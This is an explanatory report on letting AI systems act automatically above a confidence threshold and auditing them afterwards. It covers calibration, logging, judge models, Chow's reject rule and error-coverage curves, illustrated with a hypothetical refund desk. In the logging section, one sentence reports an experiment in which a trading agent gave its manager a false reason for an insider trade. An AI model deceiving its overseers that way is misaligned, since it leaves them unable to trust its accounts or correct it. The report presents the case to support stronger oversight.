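# Automating routine AI decisions above a confidence threshold and auditing them afterwards

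## How a system acts first and is reviewed later

Many organisations let an artificial intelligence (AI) system make routine decisions and carry them out without asking a person first. The system gives each decision a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the decision is to be right. Decisions that score at or above a threshold, which the organisation sets in advance, take effect at once, and the rest wait for a person. Staff later check some of the decisions that took effect automatically, a process called a retrospective audit, and correct the system where they find mistakes.

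*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) starts from an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as giving answers) with no check between its answers and its actions. Its owner can act on every answer and let every mistake through, or send every answer to a reviewer and work no faster than the reviewers do. A confidence threshold is a compromise in which the system acts on answers that score above it and sends the rest to reviewers. Some firms already work this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 deployed systems, describes teams that have a second AI model score each response, send the low-scoring responses to experts and draw a random sample of the high-scoring ones for checking. It cites only two teams for this, one of which automates the preparation of insurance approvals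 for clinicians, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is.

### Levels of automation

The idea of a machine that acts first and reports afterwards is much older than these systems. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and in particular how a person can supervise a machine that does part of the job by itself. It introduced a ten-step scale of automation that later authors reworded and reused. The FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, lists the steps. At the first step, the machine offers no help. Over the next three, it lists options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At the fifth it acts if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto. From the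 seventh step on, the system acts before any human involvement. At the seventh it "executes an action and then informs the user", at the eighth it informs the user only on request, and at the ninth only if it judges this necessary. At the tenth it acts with no human intervention.

A retrospective audit is closest to the eighth step of the scale, since auditors call up the records they want to see. The match is approximate because the scale covers whether people receive information, while an audit also needs somebody to judge that information.

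Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by applying it separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can then rank high on the first two and low on the last. With a confidence threshold, the level also changes from case to case, so the same software acts alone on one request and only prepares the file for a person on the next. Adaptive automation, a related idea in the FAA standard, shifts tasks between person and machine in real time, for example when the person is overloaded, whereas a confidence threshold shifts them according to the machine's confidence. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option.

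### The refund desk

As a hypothetical example, an online retailer's refund desk receives 10,000 requests a week. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business now sells customer service departments AI agents that can process refunds.

Fixed rules send 1,200 of the 10,000 requests straight to staff because the claim exceeds $100 or the account has a fraud flag. The system scores the other 8,800. For 7,000 of them, the score reaches the retailer's threshold of 0.90, and the system pays or refuses the refund immediately. These 7,000 decisions form the automated tier. The remaining 1,800 requests join the 1,200 in the review queue, where a person decides before anything happens.

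Coverage is the share of all decisions that fall in the automated tier, here 7,000 out of 10,000, or 70 per cent. The automated error rate is the share of decisions in that tier that are wrong. A refund decision counts as wrong if a careful reviewer who had all the facts and the retailer's policy would have decided differently. If 140 of the 7,000 decisions are wrong, the automated error rate is 2 per cent. Dividing the 140 by all 10,000 requests would give 1.4 per cent, which understates the rate because the total includes cases that people decided.

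*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) defines the same two quantities for software that reads invoices and bank statements, under the names coverage and selective risk. Selective risk is an average loss over the accepted cases, so it can count a misread payment total more heavily than a misspelt description. It equals the automated error rate when every error has a loss of one.

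Neither number describes the desk as a whole, because the people in the review queue make mistakes too. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, writes the reliability of the combined system as a sum of two terms. If *c* is coverage, *a* the share of automated decisions that are right and *h* the share of reviewed decisions that are right, then

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

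Suppose the refund staff, who get the harder cases, are right 95 per cent of the time. The desk's overall reliability is then 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.95, or 97.1 per cent, which leaves 290 wrong decisions a week. The system makes 140 of these and the staff make 150. Moving a claim from the system to a person reduces errors only if the person is more likely to decide that claim correctly.

### One claim from start to finish

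On Monday morning a customer asks for a $38 refund because a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The software collects the customer's message and photograph, the order record and the account history.

The system applies eligibility rules before it considers any score. The claim is under $100 and the account has no flag, so the claim may proceed. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026), based on interviews with merchants and platform workers, reports similar rules on real platforms, where high-value claims and flagged accounts face stricter or manual checks. Lonkar recommends that technical faults (a timeout, an unknown currency or a missing piece of evidence) also send a case to review or quarantine, so that it isn't processed automatically by default.

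The system then makes its decision. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other agents' work, describes what this involves for a retailer's refund agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for that item and confirm eligibility before it moves any money. It must refund exactly the authorised amount, and hand the case on if the customer is not eligible. The imaginary desk's system may also refuse claims by itself, so its errors can cost the customer as well as the retailer.

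The system decides on a full refund for the kettle, with a confidence score of 0.94. Because this is above the 0.90 threshold, the claim enters the automated tier. The routing step does not depend on whether the score is calibrated, meaning that decisions scored 0.94 are right 94 times in a hundred. If the scoring step had failed and returned nothing, the software would have needed a separate instruction. Lonkar points out that a missing score is different from a score of zero, and that the policy has to cover missing scores.

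The system then carries out the action, and the payment leaves within seconds. If the connection drops and the software tries again, it must not pay twice. The retailer no longer has the money and may not get the goods back either. Merchants in the Chinese interviews described buyers who, once the platform had paid the refund, started a return shipment and immediately asked the carrier to turn the parcel round, keeping both the goods and the money.

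The software logs the decision, and most claims get no further review. The retailer audits one in twenty automated decisions, chosen at random, and on Thursday the kettle refund is selected. The auditor sees that the photograph is genuine and the policy allows a refund. But the warehouse had already sent a replacement kettle on Saturday, and the refund software never consulted the shipping database where this was recorded. The refund was wrong, although the system had applied the policy correctly to the information it had.

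Because of this finding, the software now looks up replacements before it decides. The retailer also searches for every other customer who received both a refund and a replacement, which it can do only if the log is good enough. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade on financial markets, describes an incident review as working backward from a known failure to its cause, then forward to every other decision that the same cause affected.

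### What the log must hold

Ren and colleagues propose testing records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its use of software tools, its output and any human intervention. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded all five. Lonkar proposes that a production system keep similar records, along with the threshold and the reasons for the routing, but has not tried this design in a deployment. The minimum record for the refund desk is shown below.

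| Log field | Entry for the kettle claim | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Message, photograph, order record and account history as they stood on Monday | Judging the decision on the facts the system had |
| Output | Refund in full, $38 | Comparing it with the auditor's own decision |
| Confidence score | 0.94 | Testing whether scores this high deserve trust |
| Threshold in force | 0.90 | Explaining why the claim skipped the review queue |
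| Model and policy versions | Model 12, refund policy 31 | Tying an error to the set-up that produced it |
| Action taken | $38 paid at 09:14, with the payment firm's reference | Confirming that the action matched the decision |
| Sampling probability | 0.05 | Scaling the audit's findings up to the whole tier |

Some of these fields become useful only when the system changes. If the retailer lowers the threshold to 0.85 in November, a claim that scored 0.87 should be handled automatically in December but not in October, and a reviewer needs the stored threshold to tell whether the system malfunctioned. The version fields have to cover more than the model. Lonkar argues that any new prompt, validation rule or threshold creates a new version of the system for testing purposes, because the whole chain affects the outcome.

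The action needs its own entry because it can differ from the decision. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional trading agent whose own books show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Similarly, a refund desk can use the payment firm's confirmation to check what was paid.

The sampling probability is the easiest field to forget. If each claim has a one in twenty chance of being audited, each error the auditors find represents about twenty in the automated tier, so seven errors among 350 audited claims give an estimate of 140 among the 7,000. If the retailer audits expensive claims at one in five, an error found there represents only five. The retailer needs these probabilities to combine the two groups into one unbiased estimate.

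Asking the system to explain its decision is not a safe substitute for a detailed log. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, citing an experiment in which a trading agent gave its manager a false reason for an insider trade. Rerunning the decision is not a safe substitute either. In another study they review, leading models gave the same result on identical inputs only 50 to 96 per cent of the time. Vendors also sometimes update hosted models without notice, so an auditor who reruns the kettle claim and gets a refusal cannot tell chance from a changed model unless the log records the configuration.

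An entry should record the agent's steps as well as the result. An agent that refunds the right amount without verifying the customer has broken a rule, and an entry with only the amount would not show that. Ren and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and that US broker-dealers must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep a trail from which they can restore an altered record. A refund desk falls under neither rule, but it has good reason to keep entries for as long as customers and banks can still dispute a payment.

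### Three other arrangements

People sometimes describe review after the fact as "human oversight" without further detail, and the phrase covers several quite different things.

At the fifth step of the old scale, a person must approve each action the system proposes. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes an agent that recommends fixes for computer systems, which engineers then carry out. A person sees every decision before it takes effect, but this takes more staff time. At four minutes a claim, the refund desk would need about 667 hours a week to check all 10,000 requests, compared with 200 hours for the 3,000 in the review queue. Work also stops when nobody is there to approve it, so AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises developers to set time limits, after which a request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe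 default. It also advises them to require approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions and let low-risk, reversible ones run without it.

In live monitoring with a stop button, a person watches the system as it works and can halt all its decisions, but does not approve each one. This works well for faults that show up in bulk, such as refunds tripling within an hour. It works badly for single errors, because the refund desk makes an automated decision every 86 seconds, day and night, and a wrong one looks just like a right one on a dashboard. Attention also fades, and the FAA standard advises against more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a stretch. A stop button and a later audit can use the same records, but Ren and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to block an action from establishing later whether the firm can explain it and stand behind it. Most organisations with an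 automated tier will want both, and Lonkar's release plan includes a kill switch and regular audits.

The third arrangement is automation that nobody checks, which is hard to tell from the audited kind from outside. The system may keep excellent logs, but no one reads them. Sometimes this is a deliberate choice. One platform worker in the Chinese interviews said that claims of up to 20 yuan (about three US dollars) for a refund without a return mostly go straight through, and that the platform books them as an internal loss. That may well be sensible for such small sums, but it leaves the owner without knowledge of the error rate. Automatic alarms don't provide it either. They can detect a shift in the mix of claims, but as Lonkar stresses, only checks that establish the right answer for a set of cases can measure accuracy. Complaints are also a poor substitute, because customers may write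 in when the system refuses a valid claim but have no reason to when it pays out too much.

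## What a confidence score measures

The kettle refund's score of 0.94 estimated the probability that one finished decision was right, but a model can also give a confidence score before it works on a problem. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, separates the two kinds of score. A score given beforehand estimates whether the model can solve a problem like this one, while a score given afterwards estimates whether its answer is correct.

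A confidence score does not measure how serious a mistake would be. A wrong refund of $90 costs three times as much as a wrong refund of $30, but both can score 0.94. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 papers, compares opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. An agent may be equally likely to make either mistake, but it cannot take back the email. Permission to act comes from the retailer's rules and its threshold, not from a high score alone.

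### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of right decisions. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right decisions above wrong ones, whatever their values. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the retailer tries two scoring methods on the same 1,000 claims, 900 of which the system decides correctly.

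| Method | Score | Claims with this score | Decided correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| B | 0.99 | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| B | 0.95 | 200 | 124 | 62% |

Method A gives every claim a score of 0.90, and 90 per cent of its decisions are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. It is useless for routing, because any threshold automates either all of the claims or none of them. Method B is badly calibrated, since its decisions on claims scored at 0.95 are right only 62 per cent of the time, but its scores still separate the more reliable decisions from the less reliable ones. With a threshold of 0.97, the desk would automate 800 claims at an error rate of 3 per cent and send staff the other 200, which contain 76 of the 100 mistakes. A retailer who trusted Method B's scores and kept the threshold at 0.90 would automate all 1,000 claims, including all 100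 mistakes.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking gets 0.5. Method A gets 0.50 and Method B gets 0.81.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. The retailer can recalibrate by replacing each score with the share of past decisions at that score that were right, so that Method B's 0.99 becomes 0.97 and its 0.95 becomes 0.62. Recalibration leaves the claims in the same order, so it cannot correct a poor ranking.

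### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration, an analyst groups past decisions into bands by score, then calculates the average score and the share of correct decisions in each band. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. Points fall on the diagonal when the scores are perfectly calibrated and below it when they are overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average size of the gap between the two values, weighting each band by the number of decisions in it.

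In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, for example, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to solve, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that had faulty wording or that somebody had already solved, 87 remained.

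| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of problems in each, gives an ECE of 0.513 across the 87 problems. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four (24 per cent) of the 17 problems with a stated probability of at least 0.75, and 7 per cent of the rest. This is a real counterpart to Method B, although nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and the model chose the problems itself.

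Lin and colleagues note that the number and width of the bands affect ECE, sometimes enough to change which of two methods looks better. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide poor calibration in particular groups. Lonkar recommends reporting calibration separately for each document type and level of criticality, because a score may be too high for one group and too low for another.

The Brier score is calculated without bands, as the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, with a right decision counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect the result. Stating 0.5 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the mathematics forecasts did worse, at 0.351.

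All these measures depend on correctly labelled outcomes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong. Seven of those answers, across the two models, were right. A right answer with a high confidence score looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong, so mistakes by a refund desk's auditors would distort its calibration figures in the same way.

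### Where the scores come from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the refund system ends its analysis with one word, "pay" or "refuse", the software can read the probabilities of those two words and divide the larger by their sum. With 0.47 on "pay" and 0.03 on "refuse", the score is 0.94. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires the token probabilities, which many suppliers of commercial models do not provide. Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the token probabilities together tends to give longer answers lower scores, and the probability of an answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

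Token probabilities also tend to bunch near 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) examined five model families on four question sets and found that many models trained to follow instructions, though not the Mistral models, put nearly all the probability on one option, whatever the question. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) likewise found token-based scores above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers.

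*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theoretical reason. Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching real frequencies, which tends to produce calibration. Models are often then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and doesn't necessarily preserve calibration. The theory also predicts poorer calibration when a model reasons at length before answering, because the model would have to predict the distribution of its answers before writing the first word.

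Reasoning does cause problems for confidence scores in practice. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found the final answer's probabilities so saturated after a long chain of reasoning that it took most of its readings 95 per cent of the way through the chain. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher probability on the answer went with being right when reasoning was off but with being wrong when it was on, so a threshold on the score with reasoning on would have first automated the decisions most likely to be wrong.

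The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 along with its decision. This works with any model and adds a few words of output. In a variant known as P(True), the model receives its own answer in a second request and estimates the probability that it is correct. Stated numbers worked well in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, though each model made fewer than ten errors. Lin and colleagues warn that models tend to give high, round numbers and that training on human preferences can reinforce this tendency.

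A confidence score also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the scores again in two equivalent ways, and the scores for between 4 and 9 per cent of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rewording one sentence of the prompt would move between 350 and 800 of the refund desk's 8,800 scored claims into or out of the automated tier.

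A third source of confidence scores is agreement between runs. The software runs the same case several times, with some randomness in the output, and the score is the share of runs that reach the same answer. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one. Three extra runs allow only four possible scores, and in the trivia test they ranked answers less well (AUROC 0.765) than the stated number did (0.790). For actions, the software also needs a rule for what counts as the same answer, since two different database queries can return the same records.

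The last option is a separate judge model that reads the case and the decision and gives a verdict. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge on records of agents' work, labelled by whether the agent completed its task. The judge outputs a single word, and the score comes from that word's token probability, so each check takes one pass through a small model. A leading reasoning model did better on web tasks but cost about 100 times as much per decision. On customer-service dialogues, that model ranked cases no better than the small judge had before its training.

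A judge can only assess what the record contains. In one collection of code repairs, hidden tests decided whether the agent had succeeded, but the record did not include their results, and neither the small judge nor the large ones could tell good repairs from bad.

### How well models know when they are wrong

Most recent measurements find overconfidence, but how well confidence scores rank answers varies enormously from task to task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. One human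 volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5 per cent of the questions correctly, against 82.7 per cent for the most accurate model, so a less accurate decision-maker can report its own uncertainty just as well.

Models seem to be worse at forecasting whether they will complete a whole task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from three families predict, before trying, whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. The more capable models were less overconfident than the weaker ones in only one of the families.

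*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a system that automatically accepts a coding agent's work when its confidence score is high. The study used 100 software repairs that required an average of 107 changed lines across four files. One agent wrote each repair, and a second agent, built on the same model, inspected it and estimated the probability that it worked.

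| Model | Average estimate after inspection | Repairs that worked | AUROC after inspection | AUROC before the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After inspection, the ranking was barely better than a coin toss. Seeing the finished repair seems to have made the ranking slightly worse, perhaps because a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, which lowered the estimates and cost 52 cents a repair, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad repairs, which improves calibration without improving the ranking. Simple recalibration improved that model's calibration more,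 cutting its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but its AUROC stayed at 0.58. The result was close to Method A, with well-calibrated scores that hardly separate good repairs from bad ones. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the experiment covers only difficult coding work, on which the agents failed most of the time.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents are overconfident. It compared three ways of prompting them for their confidence, and the estimates were well above the success rate with all three. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to, and it recommends using the estimates only for ranking unless they are recalibrated. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points to early evidence that tools such as web search can increase overconfidence, because agents accept whatever the tools return.

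Lin and colleagues ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Some of the overconfidence appeared only late in a task and was hidden when the researchers pooled all the steps.

Training an agent on real outcomes improves its confidence scores. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the eventual result of the whole task, in text-based games and a simulated shop. Training on recorded runs raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In a live version of one game, training cut the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same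 task. At a refund desk, a trained score may therefore flag difficult kinds of claim more reliably than mistakes on easy ones.

### Unfamiliar cases

High confidence on an unfamiliar case is especially dangerous because it gives staff no reason to check the case. Models do fairly well when a question is obviously unanswerable. When *ConfidenceBench* asked for details such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the models mostly stated 25 per cent confidence, the figure for a pure guess. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did this too, but it was severely overconfident on questions that look answerable, such as what the fifth word is in a chapter of a well-known novel.

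Suppose customers start sending the refund desk AI-generated photographs of damage. The pictures resemble genuine ones, so the claims score 0.97. Past decisions with that score may have been right 97 per cent of the time, but they came from months without forgeries. Recalibrating on those months applies the old success rate to the new claims, where it no longer holds.

Language can have a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models' confidence on questions in African languages with their confidence on equally hard English questions, which separates the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. A retailer that has checked its scores only on English claims should also check them on claims in another language before automating those claims.

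The kettle claim was ordinary, but its score was misleading because the software did not have the shipping record. Lin and colleagues argue more generally that uncertainty from tools and surroundings lies outside the model, so the model cannot measure it by examining itself. A score of 0.94 can be reasonable given the evidence the system had and still be far too high for the decision it made.

### Errors that every answer repeats

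Agreement between repeated answers works as a confidence score only if a model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another, and often they don't. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model usually gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. These are old models, and nobody had recorded their exact versions, but a smaller rerun with a known version showed the same overconfidence.

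Errors that a model repeats consistently may make up a growing share of the mistakes that remain as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong and separated the errors that all 15 repeated from the rest. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors, but about as many of the repeated ones. A score based on the spread of answers detected the varying errors well (AUROC 0.82 to 0.92), but performed at chance or worse on the repeated ones (0.36 to 0.54). Token probabilities and P(True) were also less effective on repeated errors, though P(True) generally held up better.

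Reasoning adds to the effect. When Althoubi compared one model with reasoning on and off, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten tests. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 38 to 51 per cent. The model also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so majority voting was no less useful overall. But the errors that remain are the ones most likely to pass a test of agreement and enter the automated tier.

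A second, different model can catch some repeated errors. When one model in the study by Tan and colleagues repeated an error 15 times, a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Tan and colleagues also trained small detectors on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer. Adding the second model's internal activity improved the detection of repeated errors in all 16 comparisons, though this requires access to both models' internals.

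Different models can share a bias. Kaddour and colleagues had their three models predict, before any work began, whether each repair would succeed. The models agreed on 87 per cent of the tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

### Twenty fields on one invoice

A confidence score applies to a particular unit, such as a word, a field, a document or a whole task. Confusing these units can make an unreliable process look safe. Suppose software reads twenty fields from an invoice and gets each field right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole invoice is right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one invoice in five contains a mistake. To get 99 per cent of invoices entirely right under the same assumption, the software would need to read each field correctly about 99.95 per cent of the time.

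Errors in different fields are rarely fully independent. If they all fell on the same few blurred invoices, 99 per cent of invoices would be entirely correct. If no invoice had more than one error, the figure would be 80 per cent. The field scores alone are not enough to work out where the process falls in this range.

Lin and colleagues give a starker example of a task with two steps that each succeed half the time. The task succeeds half the time if the steps succeed and fail together, and never if one succeeds exactly when the other fails, but multiplying the two rates gives a quarter in both cases. Lin and colleagues also found that steps tended to succeed or fail together in a game where agents carry out household chores, so multiplying the true success rates made the agents look less reliable than they were. Multiplying the agents' stated confidences can make them look more reliable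 than they are, because those confidences are often too high.

Some errors are not confined to a single field. Lonkar points out that software can read every character of an amount correctly and still record a debit as a credit, so high confidence in the characters does not mean the transaction is right. A refund likewise depends on a series of checks, and one wrong check is enough to make the payment wrong. The retailer therefore needs a confidence score for the whole refund and has to test that score against audits of whole refunds.

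## Where to set the threshold

The refund desk's threshold of 0.90 has so far been an assumption. A retailer can instead calculate a threshold from what mistakes and reviews cost, or from the highest error rate it will accept.

### Chow's rule

The cost calculation goes back to machines that read numbers printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn or badly printed ink made some characters ambiguous, and C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, asked when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's 1957 paper, which *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints, puts a cost on a correct reading, on a rejection and on a misreading. The cheapest policy on average is to accept the most probable character if its probability is at least

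(cost of misreading − cost of rejection) ÷ (cost of misreading − cost of correct reading)

and to reject it otherwise. If a correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs 10 cents and a misreading costs $1, the threshold is 0.90.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the research that followed, points out that the penalty for rejection has to be higher than for a right answer and lower than for a wrong one. With only two possible answers, it has to be less than half the penalty for a wrong answer, because a random guess would be right half the time.

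Chow's formula treats a rejection as a fixed cost. At the refund desk, a rejected claim goes to a person, who may also get it wrong, so Lonkar adds the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. A desk that audits its automated decisions should count the audits too, as a cost of automation. Let *q* be the probability that the system's decision is right, *L* the loss from a mistake, *c* the cost of a review, *r* the share of reviewed claims that people get wrong, and *a* the average cost of auditing per automated claim. Automating is cheaper when

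(1 − *q*) × *L* + *a* < *c* + *r* × *L*,

which is the same as

*q* > 1 − *r* − (*c* − *a*) ÷ *L*.

The formula assumes that a reviewer's mistake costs as much as the system's and that audits recover no money. It also needs a calibrated score, because it weighs a probability against dollar amounts.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer $80, and a review or an audit costs $4. The retailer audits one automated claim in twenty, so auditing adds an average of 20 cents to each. Reviewers get 2 per cent of claims near the threshold wrong, compared with the 5 per cent given earlier for the whole review queue, because these claims are easier than most in the queue. Sending a claim to a person therefore costs $4 plus 2 per cent of $80, or $5.60. Letting the system decide costs 20 cents plus $80 times its probability of error. The two costs are equal when that probability is 0.0675, so the threshold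 is 0.9325, or about 0.93.

| Loss from a mistake | Threshold if reviewers err 2% of the time | Threshold if reviewers err 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.600 | 0.570 |
| $30 | 0.853 | 0.823 |
| $80 | 0.933 | 0.903 |
| $800 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| $8,000 | 0.980 | 0.950 |

If the loss from a mistake rises from $80 to $800, the threshold rises only from about 0.93 to about 0.975. It never passes 0.98, however large the loss, because a reviewer who is wrong 2 per cent of the time cannot improve on a system that is right 98 per cent of the time. For expensive mistakes, reviewers' accuracy therefore matters more than the price of their time. The retailer's existing threshold of 0.90 is almost exactly right if reviewers get 5 per cent of the borderline claims wrong, but too low if they get 2 per cent wrong.

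Claims are never worth reviewing when a mistake would cost less than about $7.90. At that cost the threshold falls to 0.5, and a calibrated score cannot be lower than 0.5 because the system picks the more likely of two options. This is consistent with the Chinese platform's practice of letting most claims of up to 20 yuan through without review.

The retailer can use different thresholds for different claims. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of rejection that varies from case to case, and the loss from a mistake can vary in the same way. A claim that scores 0.90 should go through automatically if a mistake would cost $30, but should go to a person if a mistake would cost $80.

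### The curve of error against coverage

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among automated decisions. Plotting that error rate against coverage for every possible threshold shows the organisation's options.

In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) took such measurements for a small neural network that had learned to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted player. They compared the network's choices with the script's in 30,385 situations from the scripted player's games, all kept out of training. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of disagreements among the decisions handed off at each threshold but not at the threshold in the row above.

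| Threshold | Coverage | Disagreement in the automated tier | Disagreement among newly handed-off decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.9% | |
| 0.80 | 95.1% | 2.2% | about 37% |
| 0.90 | 90.8% | 1.6% | about 15% |
| 0.95 | 84.8% | 1.2% | about 7% |
| 0.99 | 63.4% | 0.6% | about 3% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the network would handle 90.8 per cent of the situations alone and agree with the script on 98.4 per cent of those. At 0.80, it would hand off five of every 100 decisions, including nearly two where it disagrees with the script. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would add 21 handoffs per 100 decisions but catch less than one more disagreement.

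Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, proved that this pattern of diminishing returns holds generally when the probabilities are correct. With a threshold of 0.90, the automated cases nearest the threshold are wrong one time in ten, so people have to review about ten of them to find one error. With a threshold of 0.975, they have to review about forty.

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.90 limits errors to 10 per cent of automated decisions. The actual rate is lower because most claims score well above the threshold. At the refund desk, it is 2 per cent. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without knowing which decisions were wrong. For the refund desk, this means averaging the scores of the automated claims. If the average is 0.98, about 2 per cent of the decisions should be wrong, so if auditors find that 5 per cent are wrong, the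 scores are too high.

A curve holds only for cases like those it was measured on. Shin and colleagues measured theirs on recorded games, without a person or a larger model to take over the uncertain decisions. When the network played for itself, its mistakes led to situations that had never come up in the script's games, and it disagreed with the script about seven times as often as it did on those games. Similarly, a curve that a refund desk draws from last year's claims may not hold for new ones.

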